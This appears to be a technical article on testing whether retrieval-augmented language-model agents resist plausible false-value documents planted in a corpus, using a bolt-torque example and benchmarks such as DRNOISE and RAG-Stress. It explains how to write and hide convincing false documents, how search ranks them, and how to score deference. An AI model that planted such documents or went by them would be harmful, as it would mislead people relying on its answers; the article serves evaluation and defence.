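# Testing whether AI agents resolve conflicting evidence when false documents sit beside the correct source

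## How an agent comes to face two values for one quantity

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search system fetches for it, in addition to what it learned in training. Tang, Li and colleagues point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) that a model's knowledge is fixed once training ends and cannot cover a client's files or yesterday's news. A searchable collection of documents, or corpus, can supply the missing information, and its owners can update it without retraining the model. But documents in a large corpus often disagree about a fact, and some of them will be wrong. Researchers study this situation by planting a plausible false value in a corpus that also holds the correct one and checking which value the system reports.

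Suppose a corpus contains revision C of a maintenance manual, which gives a bolt's tightening torque as 24 newton metres (Nm). It also contains a short, fluent summary of the procedure that wrongly gives 28 Nm for the same bolt under the same revision. A third document, the older revision B manual, gives 22 Nm, which is correct for the bolt that revision B specifies. If a mechanic asks for the torque under revision C, the revision C manual is the gold document, meaning the one that supports the correct answer.

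### How the search works

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits every document into passages. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length, with some overlap between neighbouring passages. It is fast, but it can separate text that belongs together. In the bolt example, a cut between the heading "Revision C" and the torque table beneath it would leave a passage that gives a torque value without its revision.

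An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When the question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too. The system scores each passage vector p against the question vector q by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

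The retrieval system adds the k highest-scoring passages to the prompt beside the question, and the language model writes its answer from them.

BM25, the standard method of keyword search, needs no embedding model. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) gives its formula alongside the cosine one. For every word t of the question, BM25 adds to the passage's score the quantity

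IDF(t) × f (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ (1 − b + b L/A))

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A the average length. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is larger for words that few passages contain. The setting k₁ controls how far repetitions of a word go on raising the score, and b controls how heavily length counts against a passage.

Keyword search misses paraphrases. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026) built a RAG system for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. In *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, they mention a part that one manufacturer lists as a "washer" and another as a "spacer". A search for either word misses half the material, while a search for "bolt" returns far too much. Embeddings handle paraphrase better. According to Tang and colleagues, BM25, a keyword ranking method, is often the safer choice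 for identifiers and proper names. Many systems run both and merge the rankings.

Nobody has a reliable rule for choosing between BM25 and embeddings. In a study of code search, *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), BM25 beat embeddings on 24% of one set of queries and 21% of another, but none of the classifiers or language-model judges tested could predict from the query when BM25 would do better. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that BM25 did better on two of four Indian regulatory documents and embeddings did better on the other two.

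More importantly for the mechanic, neither method checks whether a number is right. The question contains no torque figure, so "24" and "28" add nothing to a BM25 score. Embeddings do little better, even when the question contains a figure. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two candidate answers, in this case one naming a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the correct answer nearer to the question 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The manual and the false summary will therefore tend to rank close together, in an order that depends on their wording. A summary in plain sentences may well resemble the question more than a table row does.

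### From one search to a loop

In basic RAG, the system searches once and the model answers from the results. An agent is a language model that runs the search itself. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the usual loop. In each turn, the agent reasons about what information is still missing and writes a query. The search system returns passages, which are added to the text the agent has already read. Once the agent judges that it has enough information, it answers.

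*HALT* (2026) observes that most systems leave that last judgement to the agent. If the first search for the bolt returns the summary, the agent can go on to look for the manual itself, which a system that retrieves only once cannot do. It can also stop there, since 28 Nm for the right bolt under the right revision looks like a complete answer. In the systems that Tang and colleagues examined, developers assemble the corpus beforehand and the agent does not modify it, so it cannot repair errors there.

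Agents also differ in how much of a search result they read. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, gave their agent separate tools for searching, browsing and reading. A search retrieves and stores a ranking of up to 1,000 documents but shows the agent excerpts from only five. The agent can then page further down the ranking or open a document and read it. The logs record which documents the search returned, which the agent saw in excerpt, which it opened and which it cited.

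Researchers have not settled how much the search method still matters once an agent can search again. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 830 hard questions over a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents. GPT-5 answered 55.9% correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with a strong embedding model. On the same questions, Hsu and colleagues raised GPT-5's score with BM25 to 74.6%, slightly above the 73.0% their own grader gave the earlier embedding-based run. Their result shows that a poor score with BM25 may come from its settings, but not that keyword search is as good as embeddings in general, because they tuned BM25, searched deeper and changed the reading tools all at once. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, changing a coding agent's search tool moved its score by only about 0.04, whereas scores across different language models ranged from 0.03 to 0.30.

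### Precision and recall

Precision at k is the share of the top k retrieved passages that are relevant. Recall at k is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top k. Suppose the revision C manual gives 24 Nm in two passages, the torque table and the installation procedure. A search returns five passages: the false summary, the revision B table, the revision C table, a page on storing bolts and a page on cleaning. Only the revision C table is relevant, so precision at 5 is 1/5, or 0.2. The search found one of the two relevant passages, so recall at 5 is 1/2, or 0.5.

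A real query in the Cessna study gave a similar result. It asked for the torque range of a half-inch tube fitting, which was on page 246. The system returned pages 246, 245, 244, 498 and 948. Precision at 5 was again 0.2, but recall at 5 was 1 because only one page was relevant, and the model gave the correct range. Retrieving more pages makes it more likely that the relevant one is included, but it also gives the model more irrelevant text to read. Over 400 questions, Ha and colleagues measured a recall of 69% for the top page alone and 93% for the top five.

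Both measures count the false summary and the page on cleaning as irrelevant passages, even though only the summary could lead a mechanic to overtighten the bolt.

### Kinds of distractor

A distractor is any document in the corpus that does not support the correct answer to the question. The summary is a false-value document, which states a wrong value for the quantity in question. The revision B manual is a near-miss document, which is true but concerns another version. Other near-miss documents concern another date, condition or entity. The page on cleaning is unrelated.

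Random passages seem to do little damage to a model's answers, while passages on a related subject make them worse, according to earlier work cited in *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025). The paper measures how distracting a passage is by giving a model a question and one irrelevant passage, with the instruction to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect is 1 minus the probability of that output, so a passage scores 0 if the model is certain to respond that way. Irrelevant passages near the top of a ranking scored higher than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results to put the best first, raised the average score of the irrelevant passages near the top. Better search can therefore surround the gold document with passages that are more distracting.

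The same researchers had a language model write several types of distracting passages. One type is a near miss in the sense used here, such as a passage giving the birth date of Lincoln's son Robert when the question asks when Abraham Lincoln was born. Other types put a wrong answer into a hypothetical, a denial ("It is a common misconception that...") or a hedge ("may have been"). All of these passages contain wording that shows they do not settle the question. A false-value document such as the torque summary contains no such wording, so the agent has to find its reason for rejecting 28 Nm elsewhere.

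Near misses can mislead just as badly when search ranks them above the correct source. Bacellar argues in *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) that relevance scores don't show whether a later document has overridden an earlier one, and gives examples from law, drug approvals and software security. In one, an engineer asks whether a flaw in the software library lodash is still unpatched. The original disclosure matches the question almost word for word and reports that no fix exists, which was true when it was published. The release note announcing the fix came two months later and used quite different wording, and an embedding search ranked it 420th in a corpus of 2,300 documents. When the small model GPT-4o-mini answered queries about flaws that had been patched, using embedding search, it said there was no patch 39% of the time.

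### Kinds of conflict

Once passages with different values reach the model together, the next matter is what exactly conflicts with what. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a common classification. In an inter-context conflict, pieces of text in the prompt contradict each other, as 24 Nm and 28 Nm do. In a context-memory conflict, the text contradicts what the model took in during training: a model trained on the revision B manual might answer 22 Nm from memory with the revision C table in its prompt. (A model's memory can also be inconsistent with itself, so that two phrasings of one question draw different answers, but that requires no documents.)

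A model's memory complicates any test that sets one document against another. If the model answers 24 Nm, it may have taken the figure from the manual or recalled it from training. Tang and colleagues recommend comparing the answers it gives with no documents, with the retrieved documents, and with only the gold evidence, though they add that a correct answer given with the gold evidence can still draw on memory.

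Other conflicts are only apparent, as when the figures 22 and 24 Nm belong to different revisions. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, found a similar case when they searched the web for "When did Toyota first come?". The snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years, and the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history. Official statistics produce many such cases. The test in *OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) uses 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins, in which later issues often revise figures published in earlier ones.

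Disagreement between the numbers cannot by itself reveal which kind of conflict is present. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which deals with data collected from scientific papers, borrows a test from the science of measurement, the Birge ratio:

R = √(χ² / (n − 1))

For n reported values, χ² is the sum of their squared distances from the weighted mean, each divided by the square of that value's stated uncertainty. A ratio near 1 means the values agree within their uncertainties. If each torque figure had an uncertainty of 0.5 Nm, the ratio would be about 2.8 for 24 and 22 Nm, and about 5.7 for 24 and 28 Nm. Both are well above 1, even though 22 Nm is not an error. The paper therefore treats a large ratio as a reason to check whether the values mix two conditions before calling any of them wrong.

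Cattan and colleagues also distinguish outdated information from misinformation, because an agent should prefer the newest source when information is outdated but disregard the inaccurate source when there is misinformation. Among their 458 questions with search results, annotators found 62 conflicts due to outdated information and only 5 due to misinformation. The researchers selected the questions, so these counts don't show how often each conflict occurs naturally. But plain false values were evidently hard to collect, and most earlier studies of misinformation had created them by altering texts.

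### Finding the evidence and using it

All of this work involves two questions: whether the agent retrieves the right document, and whether it then chooses correctly. A score for final answers cannot distinguish evidence that the agent never retrieved from evidence that it retrieved and ignored.

Chen and colleagues separated finding evidence from reading it by giving a model the evidence directly. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of their questions correctly when it searched with BM25 and 35.4% when it searched with embeddings. It reached 93.5% when given all the documents that human annotators had marked as supporting the answer, so most of its failures came from not finding the evidence. But the researchers had also removed every distractor, so the 93.5% measures how well GPT-4.1 reads clean evidence. It doesn't show what the model would do with a summary that gives 28 Nm beside the manual.

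In tests by Hsu and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 54.8% of its answers right and GPT-5.5 got 83.1%, although their searches returned almost the same share of the evidence documents (94.1% and 94.7%). Part of the difference in accuracy lies in what each model had read before it answered. The search figures count every document in the stored rankings, however far down, but Haiku saw excerpts from only 58.2% of the evidence documents, against 73.6% for GPT-5.5.

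For a corpus with a planted false value, the corresponding terms are acquisition failure and use failure. Acquisition failure occurs when an agent reads the summary, stops and answers 28 Nm without retrieving the revision C table, which it needed to reject the false value. Use failure occurs when an agent has retrieved both passages and still answers 28 Nm. The mechanic gets the same wrong torque either way, so distinguishing the two failures requires a record of what the agent retrieved and read.

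## How to build and score a test with false values in the corpus

Researchers usually measure the effect of a false value with a paired test. They run the same task on a clean corpus and on a noisy one, which is the clean corpus plus one document containing the false value. Since that document is the only difference between the two corpora, it is the likely cause if the agent answers 24 Nm on the clean corpus and 28 Nm on the noisy one.

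*DRNOISE* (2026), a collection of 100 such tasks, defines the corpora for each task as

clean = B ∪ E₁ ∪ E₂

noisy = clean ∪ {F}

B is a background collection, here the documents of BrowseComp-Plus. E₁ and E₂ are two sets of truthful records, either of which is enough to work out the correct answer, and F is the false-value document. F is added without removing any truthful records, so the corpus still contains enough to work out the correct answer. Adding F can still change what the agent sees, because F may push a truthful record out of the top results or prompt a different next query. *DRNOISE* counts these changes as part of F's effect. A test that held the retrieved passages fixed would exclude these changes and measure only how the agent reads those passages.

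### Choosing the quantity

The truthful documents must support exactly one answer to each question. "What is the torque for this bolt?" has two correct answers, 22 Nm under revision B and 24 Nm under revision C, so it must name the revision. If the revision C manual gives separate torques for dry and lubricated threads, a question about revision C must also specify dry or lubricated.

An answer that rests on several records needs more care. One task in *DRNOISE* is to find the supplier whose safety certification was valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on time. No single record is enough to identify the answer, Brindle Components. The agent has to match supplier codes to names in a directory, look up when each certification expires and compare scheduled arrivals with actual ones. A second set of records, from accounts and gate logs, leads to the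 same supplier. A fourth shipment might have arrived late, so the records must also show that there were only three. Any question about a total, a ranking or a complete list likewise needs evidence that nothing is missing, since an item absent from a search excerpt may still exist.

### Writing the false-value document

The false-value document should give a wrong value for the same bolt, revision and conditions, and omit the correct value. In the supplier task, this document is a short review in a trade publication that names another firm, Orison Fabrication, as meeting both criteria.

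An agent should not be able to identify the false document without weighing the evidence. A file name such as "false_summary_07" would reveal it, so *DRNOISE* names each file with a task label and a string of characters unrelated to the document's role. Its main design still leaves a clue, because the truth is always scattered over several records and the one document written for the task that states an answer outright is always false. An agent that ignored every summary would therefore do as well on the noisy corpus as on the clean one. Including correct summaries in some tasks would remove this clue, and one variant of the test does include a correct report.

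Researchers also have to check that each false document supports the wrong answer and doesn't reveal the correct one. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits one assertion in a passage so that it supports a planted wrong answer. An invented example would be changing where the "Aster Institute" was founded from Northbridge to Southbridge and leaving the rest of the passage alone. Annotators reviewed 1,000 of the paper's edits to check whether each passage supported the wrong answer, still addressed the same relation, read fluently and no longer leaked the correct answer. Only 88.1% passed all four checks. An edit that leaves the correct answer elsewhere in the passage can make a model look more robust than it is.

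### Making the false value possible to reject

Suppose the corpus held only two unsigned notes, one giving 24 Nm and the other 28 Nm, with nothing to show which is correct. The researcher knows the true value, but the agent can only guess. If the researcher swapped the labels "true" and "false", the agent would still read the same documents. Any rule for choosing between them would be right under only one labelling, so its average score over both could not exceed 50%. A high score would reflect luck or a habit, such as taking the first value in the list. The agent should report the disagreement, and a test that marks this as a failure does not measure how well it resolves conflicting evidence.

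*DRNOISE* requires a valid task's corpus to contain enough truthful evidence both to refute the false value and to identify the correct answer. The truthful facts a search has found refute the false value when they are incompatible with it, and they identify the correct answer when they are compatible with no other. Refuting usually takes less evidence. One late shipment is enough to rule out Orison, but establishing Brindle requires ruling out every other supplier.

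Researchers who generate documents with language models have to build this requirement into the generator. *RAGShaper* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce training tasks for search agents. A language model starts from a Wikipedia entity, follows a chain of facts and writes distractors as it goes. Its instructions require every distractor to be "logically distinguishable", for example by year, version or scope. They give "Founded in 2015" against "Founded in 2016" with no other context as a bad pair, and "2015 Annual Report (Audited)" against "2016 Preliminary Draft" as a good one.

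The added labels help only if the question asks for something that they settle, such as the audited figure for 2015. They may also turn a false value into a near miss, since the 2016 draft could be perfectly accurate about 2016. Tao and colleagues in fact mix several kinds of distractor:

- A "Doppelgänger" resembles the right document but has a different version, date or identifier.
- A "false shortcut" links two facts directly when the real connection runs through a third.
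- A "fragmented puzzle" gives only part of the answer.
- A "subjective fallacy" wraps a wrong claim in opinion.

A language model also writes the question, and it has to explain how a solver could tell which document is misleading. These safeguards are instructions to a model, with no independent check. The researchers keep only runs in which an agent reaches the expected answer, but an agent guessing between 2015 and 2016 would pass that filter half the time.

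*Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows a distractor to differ from the correct evidence only on a point that the question specifies. If the question asks about the 2018 version of the standard ISO 14064-1, a document describing the 2006 version qualifies. If the question asks how many teams qualified for the 2026 World Cup "according to FIFA's official statistics", a sports blog with a different number qualifies, but an article about ticket sales does not.

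The pipeline keeps a distractor only if it meets five conditions. It must target a fact that the answer uses, differ on a point the question specifies, and look relevant to a search. It must come with an audit note that records the correct fact, the alteration and the grounds for rejection. Its text must not reveal that it is synthetic or which document is correct. GPT-5.2 writes the questions and answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the distractors, so that a single model's tendencies do not shape both.

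The rule works well for near misses. The phrase "under revision C" disqualifies the revision B manual but not the false summary, which also claims to describe revision C. To satisfy the rule, the question would have to ask for the torque "according to the revision C manual", which would tell the agent which source to trust before it began. The FIFA question has this form. *DRNOISE* is stricter and requires the records themselves to contradict the claim. A document's wording, type or prestige is not enough on its own. Its tasks are closer to the mechanic's situation, in which nobody has said which document is authoritative.

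Another approach is to decide what is true before writing the documents that agents will search. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) simulates workplaces of 22 to 25 employees over 100 to 117 days. Its pipeline expands a short text, such as a set of release notes, into projects, tasks and a daily diary for each task. The diary records who reported each problem and who resolved it. The pipeline derives the questions and answers from this record and fixes the answers before it writes any emails. The emails may add detail but may not change the answers, and the agents under test see only the emails.

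A later email may contradict an earlier one, as when a team reverses a design decision, but the corpus must record and explain the reversal. In the bolt example, an engineer might email colleagues that the torque is 28 Nm. A mechanic then reports a stretched bolt, and the engineer replies that 28 came from the wrong row of the table and the correct value is 24 Nm. The corpus contains the evidence needed to reject 28 Nm, but an agent must read past the first email to find it.

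Such chains suit tests of whether an agent notices corrections. They suit a paired test less well, because deleting the mistaken email would leave the correction referring to an error that nobody had made. The four collections that Sutradhar and colleagues generated are also small, with 127 to 181 emails each, so they provide little evidence about searching a large corpus.

### Checking the background documents

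Background documents can contain evidence that nobody noticed. A page on storing bolts might reprint the revision C torque table, and an agent that read it would answer correctly even though the gold document was missing from its search record. A page that repeated the 28 Nm figure would put a false value into the clean corpus.

Yao and colleagues look for such faults with four filters. The first gives a model the question and the gold documents, and the item is faulty if the model cannot recover the answer. The second gives strong models the question alone, which they must fail to answer. The third pairs the question with each supposedly irrelevant document in turn and looks for supporting evidence. The fourth supplies only the distractors to see whether they pose a real challenge. Human reviewers then examine a sample of the surviving items, and the researchers discard any that a majority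 find defective.

Checking one document at a time can miss evidence spread over several. For example, a directory of supplier codes and a list of late arrivals by code would each look harmless, but together they could rule out Orison. Checking 100 questions against each of the 100,195 documents in BrowseComp-Plus would also take about ten million comparisons, so a practical compromise is to check only the documents that the tested agents retrieve.

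### Ruling out answers from memory

An agent may reject a false value simply because it already knows the right one. Tao and colleagues print the record of a run in which a planted document says element 115 was officially named "Davyum". The agent rejects this and answers "moscovium". But it had already named moscovium in its first recorded thought, before any search, so the run shows little about how it weighs documents.

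A model can't answer from memory if the facts are invented, such as where a fictional institute was founded, at least until the test itself enters training data. If the facts are real, researchers can run a closed-book check, which asks the model the question without any documents. Yao and colleagues use this check to discard questions that strong models can answer from memory. Zhou and colleagues want to know how often a document overrides a correct answer, so they count planted answers only on questions the model answered correctly without documents.

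A closed-book check is imperfect evidence of what a model knows. A single correct answer may be a guess, and a model that cannot produce a fact unaided may still recognise it in a document. The result applies only to the models tested, so a newer model needs its own check.

### Scoring the answers

The accuracy drop is the share of tasks solved on the clean corpus minus the share solved on the noisy one. Conditional deference is narrower. If C is the set of tasks solved on the clean corpus and D is the set answered with the planted value on the noisy one, then

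conditional deference = |C ∩ D| / |C|

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with these invented results:

| | Correct on the noisy corpus | Planted false value | Other failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved on the clean corpus | 28 | 44 | 8 | 80 |
| Not solved on the clean corpus | 2 | 13 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 57 | 13 | 100 |

The accuracy drop is 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points, and conditional deference is 44/80, or 55%. *DRNOISE* gives an identity connecting the two scores. The drop equals the number of tasks that switched to the false value, plus those lost in other ways, minus those gained, all divided by the total number of tasks. Here that is (44 + 8 − 2)/100.

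Very different behaviour can produce the same drop. If only 10 of the 80 tasks had switched to the false value and 42 had failed in other ways, the drop would still be 50 points, but deference would be 12.5%. The false document would then be disrupting the agent's work much more often than persuading it. Deference also excludes the bottom row of the table, where 13 more answers gave the false value on tasks that the agent had not solved anyway.

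With only 80 tasks in the denominator, the estimate is rough. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n tasks is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.55 ± 1.96 √(0.55 × 0.45/80)

which runs from about 44% to 66%. The corresponding interval for the drop uses the 52 tasks lost and the 2 gained. Its standard error is √(54 − 50²/100)/100, or about 5.4 points, so the interval runs from about 39 to 61 points. Both calculations treat the tasks as independent draws from a large supply of similar ones. If a researcher wrote ten tasks from one template, they may succeed or fail together, and the true uncertainty is larger.

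An agent's answers also vary from run to run. Suppose it had an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any attempt. Of 80 tasks solved in one clean run, about 16 would fail in a second clean run, while about 16 of the other 20 would succeed. Overall accuracy would barely change, but a fifth of the tasks solved the first time would fail with no false document present. Few of those failures would produce exactly the false value, 28 Nm, so this variation inflates deference less than it inflates a plain count of lost tasks. On yes/no questions, though, the planted answer is the only possible wrong one, so every such failure would count as deference. Repeating the clean run can show how often the agent gives the false value without seeing the false document.

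The misleading rate of Zhou and colleagues starts from memory instead of a clean corpus. Let K be the questions that a model answers correctly with no documents. Then

misleading rate = (questions in K answered with the planted value and not the correct one) / |K|

If a model answers 60 questions correctly unaided and gives the planted answer to 15 of them after reading the edited passages, the rate is 25%. The edited passage replaces the original in this test, so unless another passage supplies the correct answer, only the model's memory contradicts the text. The rate therefore mainly measures how the model handles conflict between the text and its memory, whereas conditional deference in a paired test measures how it behaves when the correct evidence is still in the corpus.

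The misleading rate also can't be used as a measure of the accuracy drop. It counts only the planted wrong answer, and a model that answers correctly from memory may still answer incorrectly when it reads the unedited passage. With invented facts, K should be empty, which makes the rate undefined rather than zero.

### Comparing models

Conditional deference is the share of tasks an agent solved on the clean corpus for which it gives the false value once false documents are added. It cannot fairly rank two agents that solved different tasks on the clean corpus. Suppose agent A solves 40 easy tasks and 40 hard ones there, while agent B solves only the same 40 easy ones. With the false documents added, each agent gives the false value on 12 of the easy tasks, and A also gives it on 32 of the hard ones, where the truth takes longer to piece together. A's deference is 44/80, or 55%, and B's is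 12/40, or 30%. B looks more robust, but the agents gave the false value equally often on the tasks both had solved, and B's score doesn't measure performance on the hard ones.

The accuracy drop has a related flaw. B cannot lose more than 40 points, even if false documents mislead it on every task, because it initially solved only 40. The misleading rate also uses a different set of questions for each model, and Zhou and colleagues warn that ranking models requires matched sets. Researchers can compare agents on the tasks that all of them initially solved, and report how many there were. Those tasks are probably easier, so the comparison may not hold for the rest.

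### Citations and search records

Some tests count how often an agent cites the false document. A citation is weak evidence of belief, because an agent may cite the summary to reject it, or give the false value of 28 Nm and cite the manual. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) draws on earlier work that separates citation correctness (whether the document supports the statement) from citation faithfulness (whether the model relied on the document). That work found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

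To learn what a passage does, Jain and Vedam intervene on it. They remove one retrieved passage, replace it with a related passage that does not support the answer, or duplicate it, and then run the model again. If removing the summary changes the answer from 28 to 24 Nm, the summary mattered, whatever the citations say. They also measure how far the whole run has shifted:

divergence = 0.5 × J + 0.3 × (1 if the answer changed, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × |change in confidence|

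J is the share of passages used in only one run, out of all passages used in either. Suppose the model reports using the summary and the torque table in the first run, and answers 28 Nm with confidence 0.9. With the summary removed, it reports using only the table and answers 24 Nm with confidence 0.8. J is 0.5, and the divergence is 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.57. Part of this divergence is automatic, since a model cannot report using a passage that was removed. The passage lists and confidence values are also self-reported. The method has so far covered only systems that search once.

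For agents that search repeatedly, the log of searches is more informative. *DRNOISE* records the number of searches in each run and whether the run retrieved the false document, at least one truthful record, and a complete set of the records needed to derive the answer. These measures help to separate acquisition failure from use failure, but they do not always show whether the agent found enough evidence to reject the false value. One truthful record may not be enough, as when the agent has found only the supplier directory. A complete set is more than the agent needs, since a record of one late shipment would be enough. The agents in this test also read excerpts of 512 tokens (word fragments), so they may have missed a decisive line in a document they retrieved.

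A firm diagnosis requires someone to read the search results and judge whether the truthful text in them had already ruled out the false value.

### Grading numbers

All these scores depend on the grader distinguishing 24 Nm from 28 Nm. A tolerance of 20% around the correct torque accepts 19.2 to 28.8 Nm, which includes the false value. A tolerance of 10% excludes 28 Nm but still accepts 22 Nm, the revision B value. A tolerance of 5% excludes both. Builders therefore have to set the tolerance after choosing the false value and the near misses, and keep it smaller than the gap between the correct value and the closest of these.

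Mishandling units can make a grader reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. If the correct torque is 24 Nm, a grader that checks only for "24" will reject "17.7 foot-pounds", which is the same torque. It will also accept "24 foot-pounds", which is about 32.5 Nm. Stripping punctuation before grading can also cause errors, because it turns 2.4 into 24 unless decimal points are exempt.

Lenient text matching is especially risky when the corpus contains false values, because it can mark one as correct. One of Jain and Vedam's matching rules accepts an answer if its word overlap with the reference, measured by F1 score, is at least 0.8. If the reference is "24 Nm for revision C bolt", the answer "28 Nm for revision C bolt" shares five of its six words and has an F1 of 0.83, so the rule would accept the false value.

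An answer may also mention both values, as in "24 Nm, although one summary gives 28 Nm". *DRNOISE* reads the value from a separate final-answer field, and if that field matches both values, it counts the answer as neither correct nor deferential. Zhou and colleagues compared their automatic matcher with human labels on 450 answers and found 26 disagreements. Twelve came from aliases or formatting, seven from hedged answers, five from answers naming several entities and two from explanatory text. Of the 150 answers the matcher assigned to neither value, people judged that nine gave the correct value and six the planted one.

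A language model can grade the answers and handle varied wording better, but the scores depend on which model is used. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, had a second model regrade 220 answers for faithfulness, meaning whether the retrieved text supports the answer. The two graders agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Faithfulness is also the wrong measure for this test, because an agent that reads the false summary and answers 28 Nm is entirely faithful to what it retrieved.

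## What theory predicts about larger corpora and false documents

An agent can end up with the false value because the search ranked the correct document too low, because the language model gave it too little weight while reading, or because the agent stopped before finding it. Researchers have modeled each problem mathematically, with heavy simplifications, and corpus size plays a different role in each model.

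### How a growing corpus crowds out the correct passage

Precision has a ceiling that no search method can exceed. If the corpus holds R relevant passages, the top k results can include at most min(R, k) of them, so

precision at k ≤ min(R, k) / k

If only one passage is relevant, the highest possible precision at 10 is 0.1, even when the search ranks that passage first. The revision C manual gives 24 Nm in two passages, which raises the maximum to 0.2.

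This ceiling does not depend on the size of the corpus, but each irrelevant passage added to the corpus could outrank the gold passage. Suppose each has the same small probability e of doing so. Among N such passages, an average of eN will outrank the gold one. With e = 0.0001, that average is 0.1 when N is 1,000 and 10 when N is 100,000. The gold passage usually comes first in the smaller corpus, but its average rank in the larger one is 11, just outside a list of ten.

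These averages hold whether or not the passages' scores are independent. If they are, the gold passage ranks in the top ten almost every time at N = 1,000 and about 46% of the time at N = 100,000.

Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, used the same reasoning to obtain the chance that at least one irrelevant passage outranks the gold one:

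1 − (1 − e)^N

They also calculated e for the ideal case in which passage vectors are spread evenly in all directions. An irrelevant passage outranks the gold one if its vector makes a smaller angle with the question vector. The share of directions that meet this condition shrinks quickly as the vectors get more dimensions (numbers per vector). If the gold passage has a cosine of 0.2 with the question, about one random vector in 90 outranks it in 128 dimensions, but only about one in 100 million in 768 dimensions.

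Real embeddings cluster in a small part of the space, so irrelevant passages do much better than this. Reimers and Gurevych tested the effect by adding strings of random letters and spaces to a corpus of the relevant passages for 6,980 Bing search queries. Under one 768-dimensional model, a random string outranked the relevant passage for 2.13% of queries with 100,000 strings and for 8.52% with 100 million. BM25 never ranked a random string above the relevant passage.

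So a thousand times as many strings affected only four times as many queries. If e were the same for every query, a failure rate of 2.13% at 100,000 strings would imply failure on almost all queries at 100 million. The probability e must therefore vary greatly between queries, and using a single value will overestimate how many more queries fail as a corpus grows.

The eN rule does not apply to the false torque summary, because the summary is not a random addition to the corpus. Suppose someone copied the gold passage and changed only 24 to 28. Neither search method checks which figure is right, so the false copy would have about an even chance of ranking above the original, whether the corpus held 1,000 passages or 100,000. Unrelated passages that outrank one version would usually outrank the other too, so both would fall in the ranking together as the corpus grew.

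If a false-value document is worded more like the question than the gold passage is, it could stay near the top of the results while the gold passage sinks as the corpus grows. Another test by Reimers and Gurevych shows that even a little matching text can raise a passage's rank. They gave an embedding model 100 million passages of random letters, each with a title. A nonsense passage outranked the relevant one for 0.51% of questions when the titles were also random, and for 12.08% when the titles were real ones from Wikipedia. A false-value document matches the question in its body as well as its title. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4's searches returned the false document in all 100 noisy runs, even though the corpus held about 100,000 other documents.

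### What a single vector can represent

Other theoretical work asks whether vectors of a practical length can support search in a large corpus at all. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a corpus of n documents in which any group of k documents might be the right answer to some question. They require that for each group, some question vector scores every member at least 2γ above every other document. All vectors have length 1 and d dimensions. They prove that

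C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of possible groups. The proof compares volumes. Question vectors that return different groups must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for only so many.

With γ = 0.1 and 100,000 documents, the bound requires at least 10 dimensions for pairs of documents and 42 for groups of ten. For 100 billion documents, it requires at least 21 and 100 dimensions. Common embedding models have several hundred to about 4,000 dimensions, which is more than the bound requires for a question with one or two relevant documents.

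Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, determined how many dimensions are enough to achieve the widest possible margin γ. For groups of k documents in a corpus of n, the number needed is proportional to k log(n/k), so it grows only logarithmically with the corpus. They also showed that the widest margin is about 1/(2√k) however many dimensions are available, which is 0.05 for groups of 100 documents. Weller and colleagues calculated that groups of this size need at least 329 dimensions in a corpus of 100,000, but they assumed a margin of 0.1, which no embedding can achieve for groups that large. If any positive margin is acceptable, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for a corpus of any size, but the gaps between scores may be extremely small.

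Embedding models in use fall well short of what their dimensions allow. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short profiles of people and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?". Each question had two correct profiles. Embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100 results, while BM25 came close to a perfect score. In a version with only 46 profiles, the models still failed to place all the correct ones in their top 20. Yet when the researchers fitted vectors directly to the correct answers, ignoring the text, 12 dimensions were enough. (BM25 has its own weakness: its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the items with synonyms.)

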